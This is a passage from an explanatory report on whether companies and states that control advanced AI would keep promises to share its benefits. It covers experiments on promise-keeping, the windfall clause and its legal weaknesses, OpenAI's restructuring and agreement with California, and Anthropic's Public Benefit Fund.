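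Without messages, 44% of the B players cooperated. When B could first send A a handwritten note, 67% did. In another version, where both players got $7 if A opted out, notes raised cooperation from 25% to 49%. These notes had no legal force, and the players played together only once. Messages from A to B made no clear difference, so the increase depended on B writing the note.

Among the B players who could write notes, 79% of those who made a promise cooperated, compared with 33% of those who didn't. That gap overstates the effect of promising, because people who already mean to cooperate are more likely to promise it. Comparing sessions with and without notes is more reliable, and cooperation was a little over 20 percentage points higher in the sessions with notes.

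Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the effect to *guilt aversion*, a dislike of letting people down. In their model, betrayal earns B an extra $4 but brings guilt equal to 10 × γ × τ, where γ is how sensitive B is to guilt and τ is B's guess at how likely A thinks B is to cooperate. B cooperates if the guilt is greater than 4. This requires a γ above 0.5 if B thinks A is 80% confident of cooperation, and above 2 if B thinks A is only 20% confident.

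On this account, distrust can be self-fulfilling. Holders of power who know that nobody believes their promise would feel little guilt about breaking it, because they wouldn't be letting anyone down.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested this against a simpler explanation, that people want to keep their word. He had 192 students in Jena exchange messages in pairs before a random draw made one of each pair the dictator. The dictator could keep €14, or take €10 and give the partner a five-in-six chance of €12. Before the dictators chose, Vanberg gave half of them a new partner, told them about the switch and let them read the new partner's earlier conversation. He didn't tell the recipients, so a switched recipient who had received a promise still expected someone to honour it.

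Dictators who had made a promise to their partner cooperated 73% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had promised nothing. But when dictators who had made a promise were given a new partner who had received one from someone else, they cooperated only 54% of the time. They seem to have felt bound by their own promises. Guilt over disappointing the recipient can't explain the difference, because dictators thought recipients had about the same expectations whether the promise came from them or from someone else.

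This is good news for recipients who openly doubt a promise, because the holder of power may feel bound by it even if few people believe it. There is also some evidence that this feeling comes from within. Other researchers repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment with stricter anonymity, so that participants wouldn't worry about what the experimenter thought, and got about the same results.

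Vanberg's experiment is a bad sign for promises that have to outlast the person who made them. Dictators who were given a new partner knew that someone else had promised that partner something, but they treated the partner about as well as one who had been promised nothing. A new chief executive who inherits a pledge is in much the same position, although the two dictators had no connection with each other, while a new president may think of a predecessor's promise as the country's own. A recipient who relies on personal honour has to hope that the same person stays in charge or that the successor feels bound by the promise.

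### From students to companies and states

These experiments count against the view that everyone is purely selfish. Many people give up money for a stranger they will never meet, and making a promise leads more people to do so. The experiments are much less useful for predicting how much a holder of power would give, because List could shift the average result from giving money to taking it by changing the options.

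The median sum at stake in the ultimatum experiments was $10. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that going from the smallest stakes to the largest lowered offers by less than 6 percentage points. But even the largest stakes were only 17.6% of a country's yearly output per person, or about two months' worth. Someone who gives away a few dollars in a laboratory may behave differently with a trillion. People making ultimatum offers also had to worry about refusal, which may partly explain why larger stakes changed their offers so little.

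A holder of power has to pay every year, and generosity may wear off. The students in Vanberg's experiment became less cooperative over the eight rounds, although they met a new partner each time. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that people who had played before made lower offers.

The dictators in these games have no rivals who could get ahead by giving less. In a close race between AI companies, investors might replace a leader who chose to give away 28% of the income. The people who win such races may also be less inclined to give than the average student, though these experiments don't test that.

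The evidence here comes from individuals, but companies and governments decide through boards, committees and ministries. Oosterbeek and colleagues deliberately left out experiments in which groups made the decisions. Someone who personally wrote a promise may feel bound by it, but it is less clear who in a large organisation would feel bound.

Anonymity may have the opposite effect. A dictator in a laboratory game can keep the money without any friend finding out, whereas much of the world would be watching a holder of advanced AI. If people give partly to look good, experiments with strangers could understate how much such a holder would give, provided the holder still cares what others think.

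### Whose opinion still matters

Lenders, customers and allies prefer to deal with people who keep their word, but a reputation for doing so loses its value as a powerful person stops needing partners. People also want others to think well of them for its own sake, and that wish could last even after they need nothing from anyone.

Employees have influence as long as the company needs them. They can resign, speak to journalists or refuse orders. A company whose AI systems do most of its research would need far fewer people and could choose ones who agreed with its leaders. Its last few indispensable engineers might have more leverage than thousands of staff have now, but the people promised a share of the benefits would be relying on a very small group to take their side.

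**Voters at home** matter to a government as long as it has to win free elections. Their influence could strongly protect payments to citizens. It protects payments abroad less, because voters who want a larger cheque themselves have a reason to keep the money in the country. An elected government could become more popular by breaking its promise to a foreign recipient.

**Peers and posterity** are the audience most likely to keep influencing someone with overwhelming power. A founder or head of state may still want the respect of family, friends, other leaders and future historians. Unlike customers' goodwill, this respect remains valuable to someone who has become self-sufficient. But sharing AI's benefits may not be the best way to earn it. Rulers have often sought admiration through conquests and monuments, and a founder's friends might be more impressed by a city in space than by a monthly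 payment to people they have never met.

A holder of power can also win respect for less than it would cost to keep its promise. List notes that when dictators can take money, they have many ways to show that they aren't entirely selfish, such as taking a little less than they could. A holder might likewise pay a tenth of what it owed, hold a ceremony and get most of the credit. If it also controlled much of what people read, it might get the credit without paying anything. The family in Lagos would then depend on the people the holder wants to impress knowing about the promise and caring whether the money arrived.

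## The windfall clause: a contract to share extreme profits

A company that puts its promise in a contract gives someone the right to sue if the money doesn't arrive. The best-known contract of this kind for AI is the *windfall clause*, which a company signs while enormous profits are still unlikely. If those profits come, the company must give away part of them.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" that superintelligence should be developed only to benefit everyone and should serve moral ideals that most people could accept. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to one of the book's chapters, quotes the principle in full. Bostrom suggested that a company could act on it by letting shareholders keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and sharing the rest equally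 among all people. States could agree to something similar for any country whose economy grew beyond, say, 90% of world output.

Bostrom expected that adopting such a rule would cost a company almost nothing, since hardly any company would ever reach the ceiling. He added that the guarantee is valuable only to the extent that people can trust the commitment.

### What the company would owe

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) turned the suggestion into a draft design. A company that builds or uses advanced AI signs a contract with a *distributor*, an organisation that will receive the money and spend it or pass it on. The company signs early, before it has a clear prospect of a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues set the rough threshold for a windfall at yearly pre-tax profits of 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

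The share a company owes rises in brackets, as with income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with one possible schedule, applied to a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
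| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company gives away just under 10% of its profit. In an economy the size of today's, about $126 trillion, the same $5 trillion profit would be a larger share of world output, so the company would owe about $759 billion, or roughly $93 for every person alive.

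Tying the brackets to world output reserves the term "windfall" for profits that are large relative to the economy, but it also means that a company can owe less on the same profit as the economy grows. If AI made the world economy ten times as large, a $5 trillion profit would fall in the 1% bracket and the company would owe only about $37 billion. Ten such companies would together give away less than 1% of their profits. The clause therefore does much more for recipients if one company captures nearly all the profits than if several companies each make large ones.

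The small payments in the 1% bracket give the company and the distributor some practice while little is at stake, and they make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound. In 2018, according to O'Keefe and colleagues, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach that bracket. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of world output.

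After that, the amount owed rises steeply. A company whose profits grew from 1% to 10% of world output would owe about 200 times as much. In the repeated game, a growing holder stopped paying even when it owed a constant share, and under the windfall clause the share rises with profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues describe several possible distributors. One is a panel of experts that funds the most effective projects it can find, and another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. They want people around the world to have some voice in how the distributor spends the money. But the clause gives those people no decision rights over the AI. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should control it, and if the company paid in shares, those shares would carry no vote.

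### Why a company might sign

The clause is voluntary, so it has to appeal to the company. The company would benefit early and would pay only later, if ever. Customers might think better of a company that had signed. Researchers might be keener to work there. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. Governments might also be less inclined to seize the company or tax it heavily.

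A company worried about criticism and nationalisation has made a similar offer before. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

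To estimate the cost of signing, O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that in 2019 a company has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year forever, starting in 2060. Discounted at 10% a year, the whole commitment costs about $649 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave about $414 million in that year alone (both in 2010 dollars).

By the same arithmetic, if the company instead has an even chance of owing those payments, starting in five years, the commitment costs about $1.4 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. The companies that recipients would most like to bind therefore have the most to lose by signing. O'Keefe and colleagues treat a company's willingness to sign as mild evidence that it doesn't expect a windfall soon.

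### Why company law probably allows it

Directors have to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, so giving away hundreds of billions of dollars might seem to breach their duty. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware law, because many large American companies are incorporated there. Delaware courts rarely second-guess business decisions, and they accept charitable gifts of a reasonable size. They use the federal limit on tax deductions for such gifts, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable.

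A large windfall payment could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the company signed. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, a year when the company was valued at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. The options were probably reasonable when Facebook granted them, even though that sum looks absurd as pay for running such a small company.

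Shareholders would also have only about three years from the signing to bring a challenge, because in Delaware carrying out an old contract doesn't count as a new wrong. By the time the payments became large, it would probably be too late to object.

This argument seems fairly strong for a company that signs when a windfall is remote, though no court has ruled on such a contract. It is weaker if the windfall is close at signing, because the expected cost is then already enormous.

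### Ways out of the contract

A company that wanted to avoid paying could record its profits in a subsidiary that had not signed the clause, perhaps in another country. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues propose binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits, wherever it earns them. The company also could not avoid paying by giving everything to shareholders first, because the law requires it to allow for its debts before it pays dividends.

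Selling the AI is a more serious way to escape the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a sale wouldn't help, because the price would count as profit and the company would owe part of it under the clause. Their argument holds if the company sells for cash at full value. But suppose only a few insiders know how valuable a new system is. They could have the company sell it early and cheaply to another firm in return for shares in that firm, then pass those shares on to the company's own shareholders. The shareholders would still own much of the system, but the company that signed the clause would never earn the windfall.

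A contract can require both sides to act in good faith, which might forbid such a trick. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a law student's forum post, warns that English courts have traditionally been hostile to such duties and might interpret them narrowly. It recommends stating the clause's purpose at the start of the contract and listing specific things the company may not do. For example, the company might have to give the distributor a day's notice before transferring its technology in exchange for shares, leaving time to ask a court to stop the deal.

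A company could also avoid paying by reporting low profits. One that spends nearly all its revenue on research and computing may never show a windfall, however powerful it becomes. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing the payment on the company's stock market value instead, which managers can't easily push down without upsetting shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

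The distributor, which is the other party to the contract, may be unable or unwilling to enforce it. Only someone with *standing*, the legal right to bring a particular claim, can take the company to court. The family in Lagos probably wouldn't have it, because the contract is between the company and the distributor. If the distributor is an American charity that misuses the money, usually only a state attorney general can sue its managers, and attorneys general have little incentive to. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the distributor's charter should give an outside party the right to monitor the managers and sue them.

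That doesn't help much if the company picks a friendly distributor. A charity that the founder chairs, or that relies on the company for its budget, might accept a late payment or a reading of the accounts that favors the company. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* describes the extreme case, in which the chief executive gets "a massive slush fund for political pet projects". The company would then meet the terms of its promise, but the public might get very little.

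### The remedies problem

If a company earns a windfall and misses a payment, a court can work out the debt from the schedule. A breach before the windfall is much harder to deal with, for instance if the company sells its most promising system to a firm that hasn't signed. The distributor has then lost only a chance of future money, and the court has to decide what that chance was worth.

English courts usually award enough money to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. When the loss depends on something that might never have happened, the judge estimates how likely it was. If the chance was only speculative, the judge awards nothing for it.

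Suppose the company privately knows it has an even chance of owing payments worth $1 trillion. Keeping the contract costs it $500 billion on average. If it breaks the contract and the judge puts the chance at 1%, it pays $10 billion plus legal fees. If the judge dismisses such profits as science fiction, it pays nothing to the distributor. Judges are probably less likely to do that now than when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, but they would still have to choose between very different forecasts, and the company would have the best information.

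The court could instead order the company to do what it promised, which lawyers call *specific performance*. English judges don't have to grant this, and they tend to refuse if money would be an adequate substitute. It can easily seem adequate here, because the clause is a promise to pay money. Judges also refuse if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith. A company that had already sold its system to an honest buyer might therefore be safe from the order.

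*England & Wales & Windfalls* lists the lack of useful remedies as the most worrying problem with the clause under English law, and says it has no easy fix. Other countries with legal systems descended from England's calculate damages in broadly similar ways, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to England and Wales.

Drafters can reduce this problem by having the contract send disputes about value to a panel of experts, although the company would presumably push for experts who doubted that a windfall was coming. The contract could also promise a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order someone to hand over something the other side can't buy elsewhere. Neither change would undo a sale to an honest buyer.

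### Leike's objection and O'Keefe's replies

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could draft the clause well enough to stop a company from escaping it. His 2020 critique was made public in O'Keefe's *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022). Leike imagined a company with profits of $11 trillion a year, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for just that year. The people drafting the clause today might have $10 million, so their contract would have to survive an attack by someone with a million times their budget.

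He could find no legal battle in which one side outspent the other by close to a million to one. When American states sued the tobacco companies, the states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion. At a million to one, the companies would have had about $8,000 to spend. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars against two campaigners who had about £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

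Leike's figures fit Bostrom's version of the clause, in which the company gives away everything above a trillion dollars. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, a company with $11 trillion in profits would owe about $2 trillion in an economy the size of today's. The imbalance would then be closer to 200,000 to one, still far beyond any precedent.

One answer is that spending on lawyers has diminishing returns. Once a company has hired the best lawyers and examined every document, another billion dollars probably changes little, and the result depends on the judge and the contract's wording. This is a good reply about arguments in court, but it is less convincing about lobbying for a new law or bribing an official, where more money might keep helping.

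O'Keefe proposed several ways to make the contest more equal, including giving the claim to one recipient or a few, because billions of people with tiny claims would struggle to organise a lawsuit. This would give someone a strong reason to sue, but the company would also have fewer people to win over.

He also wanted *fee-shifting*, which would make the company pay the legal costs of those who try to enforce the clause. This would address much of Leike's point about budgets, especially if the company had to set the money aside in advance. If it pays only after losing, the recipient still has to fund the case until then, and a company that can defeat the main claim can also avoid the fees.

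Lenders protect themselves with *covenants*, which are side promises about how a borrower will behave, and O'Keefe would include some of these in the windfall clause. The company might have to keep its accounts in a certain way, stay in a particular country, and compensate the recipient for certain losses. Covenants seem to be the best way to stop a company from hiding profits or moving abroad to avoid paying. A recipient could object as soon as the company broke one, perhaps years before a windfall, while courts could still make the company pay.

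O'Keefe's preferred solution was to turn the obligation into a *security*, a financial claim that investors can buy and sell. Pension funds and banks might then own part of it, which would give them their own reasons to enforce it. A market price would also give a judge some evidence of what the lost chance was worth, which would ease the remedies problem. But the price would reflect any doubts about whether the company would pay, so it might be lowest when the protection mattered most. A charity that sold its claim would have the sale money for certain but lose its share of any later windfall.

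These replies deal fairly well with a company that is rich and evasive but still obeys court orders, but they do much less about one that courts can't control. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court, but that access would also depend on the company keeping its promise.

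A strong government in the company's home country could also take much of the windfall for its own citizens, because a private contract can't override a tax. A family in Lagos would then be relying on money that another country had decided to keep.

### Would rivals in a race sign?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies whether competing AI companies would want to join a windfall clause, and whether they would want to leave after learning who was ahead. It finds that companies often gain by joining, because the clause makes the race between them less dangerous.

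They started from an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each company has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. *Enmity*, e, measures how much a company minds a rival winning, from 0 (as good as winning itself) to 1 (as bad as the disaster).

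If everyone knows everyone else's capability, the leader can choose only as much safety as its lead allows. Writing Δ for the gap in capability between the leader and the next company, the leader chooses

safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster.

Now suppose the winner has to give a share τ of the prize to good causes, and that every company values a donated dollar at v times a dollar the winner keeps for itself. The companies are competing for less, so the clause multiplies enmity by

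(1 − τ) / (1 − τ(1 − v)).

If v is 0.8, a pledge of about 65% lowers enmity from 0.5 to 0.2, and the leader can then choose full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.87, even though it has promised away most of the prize, because there is much more likely to be a prize.

Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company is bound alone. In what the researchers treat as a typical race, two companies that don't yet know who is ahead would both agree to give away the whole prize if they valued a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. Once they know their positions, valuing it at 50 cents is always enough for some worthwhile clause to exist, provided the leader wasn't already going to be fully safe. In the example above, about 29 cents would be enough. Companies are generally more willing to join when the race is more dangerous.

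But the effect depends entirely on companies caring about the good causes. If v is zero, the formula above equals 1 whatever the pledge, so the race is as dangerous as before and the pledge only makes the winner poorer. The choice of distributor also matters, since the losers will put little value on donations that the winning chief executive directs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a model in which sharing the prize equally between rivals removes the rush to deploy, but that gives competitors a reason to insure one another, not to pay the public.

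Bova and colleagues call the clause credible because companies that join early would rarely prefer to have no clause after they learn who is ahead. This useful result shows that companies have little reason to leave during the race, but it doesn't show that the winner would pay afterwards. In the example, after a race that ends without disaster, the winner gets about 0.87 if it pays and 1 if it doesn't. Bova and colleagues assume that it pays, although they mention that it might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings.

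The clause can fail long before anyone breaks it. If the other companies expect the winner to cheat, they will compete for the whole prize again, and in the example the leader's safety falls back to 0.4.

Getting everyone to join is also difficult in practice. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that Britain's competition regulator might treat a widely advertised, industry-wide clause as an illegal arrangement between competitors. That would make the contracts void in Britain and could bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The post considers this unlikely, but still advises companies and industry bodies not to publicly encourage others to sign. If competitors can't safely recommend the contract to one another, it is hard to see how all of them would join.

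### Has anyone signed?

As of December 2026, no AI developer was publicly known to have signed a windfall clause of this kind. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *windfall clause*, describes it as a proposal and names no signatory. A company could have signed one in secret, but a secret contract would earn the company no goodwill and give recipients nothing to rely on.

Some companies have made related promises. OpenAI capped its early investors' returns, but it did so through its own corporate structure rather than a windfall clause. Before going public in 2004, Google said it would give about 1% of its equity and profits, in some form, to a foundation, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through in 2005. This is an example of a company keeping its word, but the share was small and Google had little time to change its mind.

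A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft came closer to the windfall clause in that it depended on a future breakthrough in AI. If OpenAI achieved *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, noted that the term appeared to end on 27 April 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft instead got a licence that runs through 2032, and both companies said the new terms were clearer and more predictable.

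The two companies could agree to change the contract, so neither had to break it. A company and its distributor could change a windfall clause in the same way, perhaps replacing a large but uncertain future payment with a modest one now. The family in Lagos could stop them only if the original contract had given someone outside the deal the right to object.

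## Company charters, trusts and public benefit funds

Besides signing contracts, a company's leaders can write limits into its *charter*, the document that sets out its purpose and the rights of each class of shares, or give money or votes to a separate body such as a charity or a trust. They hope the promise will survive if they change their minds or a new chief executive takes over. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried several versions, which differ in who can change them, who can go to court over them, and what the intended beneficiaries can do for themselves.

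### OpenAI's cap on investor returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money, and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI planned lower caps for later investors. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

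The cap worked like a very steep windfall clause. The nonprofit might get little if OpenAI was only moderately successful, but it would get nearly all further profit once investors had reached their limits. The nonprofit also controlled the company, so in theory it could collect its share without suing.

That control also made the cap easy to change, because OpenAI's board and its investors could agree on new terms among themselves. According to press reports in 2023, they had already agreed to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would pass 600 times within ten years and 3,800 times within twenty, so profits might never exceed the cap and reach the nonprofit.

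In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap. Its profit-making arm became a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

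Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given one reason in a letter to employees that May. He wrote that the capped structure made sense when it looked as if a single project might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. OpenAI also needed enormous sums, and investors wanted ordinary shares. The newsletter Market Memo says they wanted clarity and an easier way to sell. SoftBank, one of the largest investors, could reportedly cut its planned investment if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year.

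In this case, investors were ready to impose a loss on a company that kept its promise, whereas outsiders in the repeated game did so to a holder that broke one.

### What the nonprofit gave up

The table compares the old claim with the new one, assuming the caps let investors and employees receive $1 trillion in total. This figure is invented because OpenAI's caps varied between funding rounds and it did not publish the total. The table leaves out the warrant, which would raise the new claim in the bottom row.

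| What OpenAI turns out to be worth | Old claim: everything above $1 trillion | New claim: 26% of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The new claim is better if OpenAI is worth up to about $1.35 trillion, and much worse above that. If OpenAI has a 10% chance of being worth $20 trillion and otherwise ends up at $500 billion, the old claim is worth $1.9 trillion on average and the new one about $640 billion. Even with only a 1% chance of reaching $20 trillion, the old claim is worth slightly more.

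But those averages assume that OpenAI would pay. The old claim was worth something only if OpenAI became one of the richest organisations in history, which is also when the nonprofit would have had the most trouble collecting. If the nonprofit had a one-in-three chance of collecting in that case, the two claims would be worth about the same.

The new stake is probably easier to defend. The Foundation owns common stock alongside other investors, so OpenAI can't easily withhold a dividend from the Foundation while paying one to Microsoft. The Foundation can also sell shares now and spend the money long before any windfall. Its percentage of the company can still shrink if OpenAI issues new shares to others.

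One can reasonably defend the swap as trading a huge but doubtful claim for a smaller, firmer one. It is harder to say whether the nonprofit got a good price, because it needed someone to bargain hard on its behalf, and all but one of its directors were also going to sit on the board of the company on the other side of the deal.

### The agreement with California

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so the attorneys general of both states could challenge the restructuring. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI abandoned the part of the plan that would have ended nonprofit control. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes a year-and-a-half investigation that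 ended in concessions on the use of charitable assets, on safety, and on keeping OpenAI in California.

OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, recorded the terms in a memorandum of understanding. OpenAI agreed that the safety committee of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, would have the power to halt a release, and that within a year the Foundation would add a director who did not sit on the company's board.

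The OpenAI Foundation controls the company through a special share, which it would keep even if it sold its entire 26% stake. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that this share lets the Foundation choose nearly the whole board and gives it sole authority over "safety and security decisions". They belong to a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, and they complain that the company's articles never define those decisions.

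The attorneys general were an effective external check. They did not have to win a trial, because OpenAI could hardly raise money on its new terms while they might still object. They probably have less leverage now that OpenAI has its new structure. To enforce the memorandum, Bonta would have to investigate and perhaps sue. Bracy reports that Bonta's office has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

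A year after the deal, critics judged in *OpenAI Report Card* that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent behind them. The Foundation added its extra director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. That left nine of its eleven directors on both boards. The critics also fault OpenAI for dropping the word "safety" from its mission statement and for closing four safety teams. They say the closures took place over roughly two years, so at least some came before the agreement.

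These are campaigners' findings, and some are interpretation, such as the suggestion that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move. The number of shared directors is much easier to check, and it matters more for benefit-sharing. If OpenAI treated the Foundation's stake unfairly, the Foundation's board would have to act against a company that most of its members also direct. Those directors might be accused of disloyalty to the company if they acted, or to the charity if they didn't.

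*Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the Foundation committed $1 billion to expanding its grants earlier in the year. That is less than 1% of what its stake was worth in October 2025. The board decides how fast to spend the rest and on whom.

### Why the public usually can't sue

OpenAI's mission is to benefit "all of humanity," which includes a family in Lagos. That family could not sue OpenAI for neglecting its mission, because charity law in the United States generally leaves enforcement to state attorneys general.

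The law has good reasons to let one official act for the public as a whole. A charity's money is for a broad group, such as the sick or the poor, and no one in the group can claim a particular dollar as theirs. If every member of the public could sue, a charity might face thousands of lawsuits from people with conflicting ideas of its purpose, and spend money on lawyers that should have gone to the people it serves. Donors usually can't sue either, because a completed gift no longer belongs to them.

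Some other people can sue. In California, they include a charity's directors and officers, anyone with a contractual or property interest in its assets, and anyone the attorney general authorises to sue. Someone who only hopes to receive a grant does not qualify.

An attorney general is a strong external check on an ordinary charity but a more doubtful one on a company that could become richer than the state. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also answers to California voters. The concessions he announced included OpenAI staying in the state, which may make the company easier to supervise but also brings California jobs and tax revenue. People abroad got nothing comparable, and they can't vote out an attorney general who neglects them.

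Becoming a public benefit corporation does little to help the intended recipients hold a company to its promises. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a substantial holding can sue over whether the directors have balanced profit against the public purpose. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors also owe no duty to outsiders merely because the public purpose concerns them.

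Elon Musk had a better claim to be heard than most people, since he helped found OpenAI and gave it millions of dollars. In *Musk v. Altman*, filed in 2024, he argued that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust, meaning an obligation to use donations for the charity's original purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves by building a business on those donations. The case ended in May 2026 with a finding that he had sued too late.

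That finding did not settle the main question, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders broke a binding promise to the public when they turned a charity's research into a very valuable company.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a promise weakens step by step. OpenAI created its profit-making arm in 2019, reportedly loosened the caps on investors' returns by 2023 and removed them in 2025. Someone who sued at the first step might have been told that no harm had occurred yet, because the nonprofit was still in control and there was no surplus to divide, but anyone who waits for clear harm may miss the deadline. A short time limit would protect a windfall clause from late challenges by shareholders, but in OpenAI's case it helped the company.

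The case still made documents public. *OpenAI Report Card* relies on them for its claim that Altman and two other OpenAI leaders held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Recipients need to know about such deals because a company can use them to move money to insiders before it counts its profits, although owning part of a supplier does not prove that the contract was unfair. Outsiders can seldom force a company to reveal these deals without a lawsuit.

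### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business form, and Anthropic owns all of it. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the fund is not a charity and has no control over the AI company behind it.

The October plan to put 5% of Anthropic's shares into the fund depended on stockholder approval. Anthropic seems to have got it, since the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026) says the final prospectus records the transfer as complete. The fund holds about 847 million non-voting shares, worth about $70 billion at the $83 price at which Anthropic (2026) sold shares to the public in November.

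Anthropic chose an LLC so that it could switch between forms of giving. A charity can find it hard to pay individuals directly, and Anthropic has mentioned such payments as a possible response to job losses from AI. The choice also means fewer checks. Pollard and Grantham-Philips point out that an American foundation has to pay out at least 5% of its endowment each year, while an LLC has no minimum payout and has to disclose less. But Anthropic gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity, which gives it a financial reason to pass them on.

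For now, Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out. Once the board approves a separate governance system for the fund, four managers will take over: chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, co-founder Jack Clark and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust that appoints most of Anthropic's directors. In November, Anthropic had still not published the details, so no public rule required the fund to pay anyone by a particular date. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement reflected "more of an intention to do things in the future".

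Anthropic has also promised that none of the shares in the fund will pay for lobbying or political donations. This limit is sensible because a fund of this size could otherwise buy influence over the governments that are supposed to supervise the company. But Anthropic is making a promise about its own property, and recipients have no obvious way to enforce it.

Moving the shares still makes the promise stronger. Anthropic has fixed the amount, the new investors knew about it when they bought their shares, and reversing the transfer would be public and embarrassing. Yet the transfer does not protect recipients if the leadership's aims change. The owner of an LLC can generally rewrite its internal rules, so future leaders could delay payments or choose projects that also help Anthropic's business.

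According to 日本時事新聞, the board may add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund when the share price rises 50% above the flotation price, to $124.50, and again after each further 50% rise. The closing price must be above the threshold on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days, and the average over the last ten days must be above it too.

If the share price rose tenfold, it would pass five thresholds, and the fund could own roughly 15% of the company. This resembles the rising brackets of a windfall clause, except that the board decides each time whether to add anything, and it would make its largest gifts when Anthropic was strongest.

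### The founders' and employees' pledges

Anthropic counts about 20% of its shares as dedicated to the public good, but the fund accounts for only a quarter of that. Most of the rest comes from pledges by the company's founders and employees.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

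| Part of the plan | Size | Value at $83 a share | Who can still hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares already in the fund | 5% of the company | About $70 billion | Anthropic's board, and later the fund's managers |
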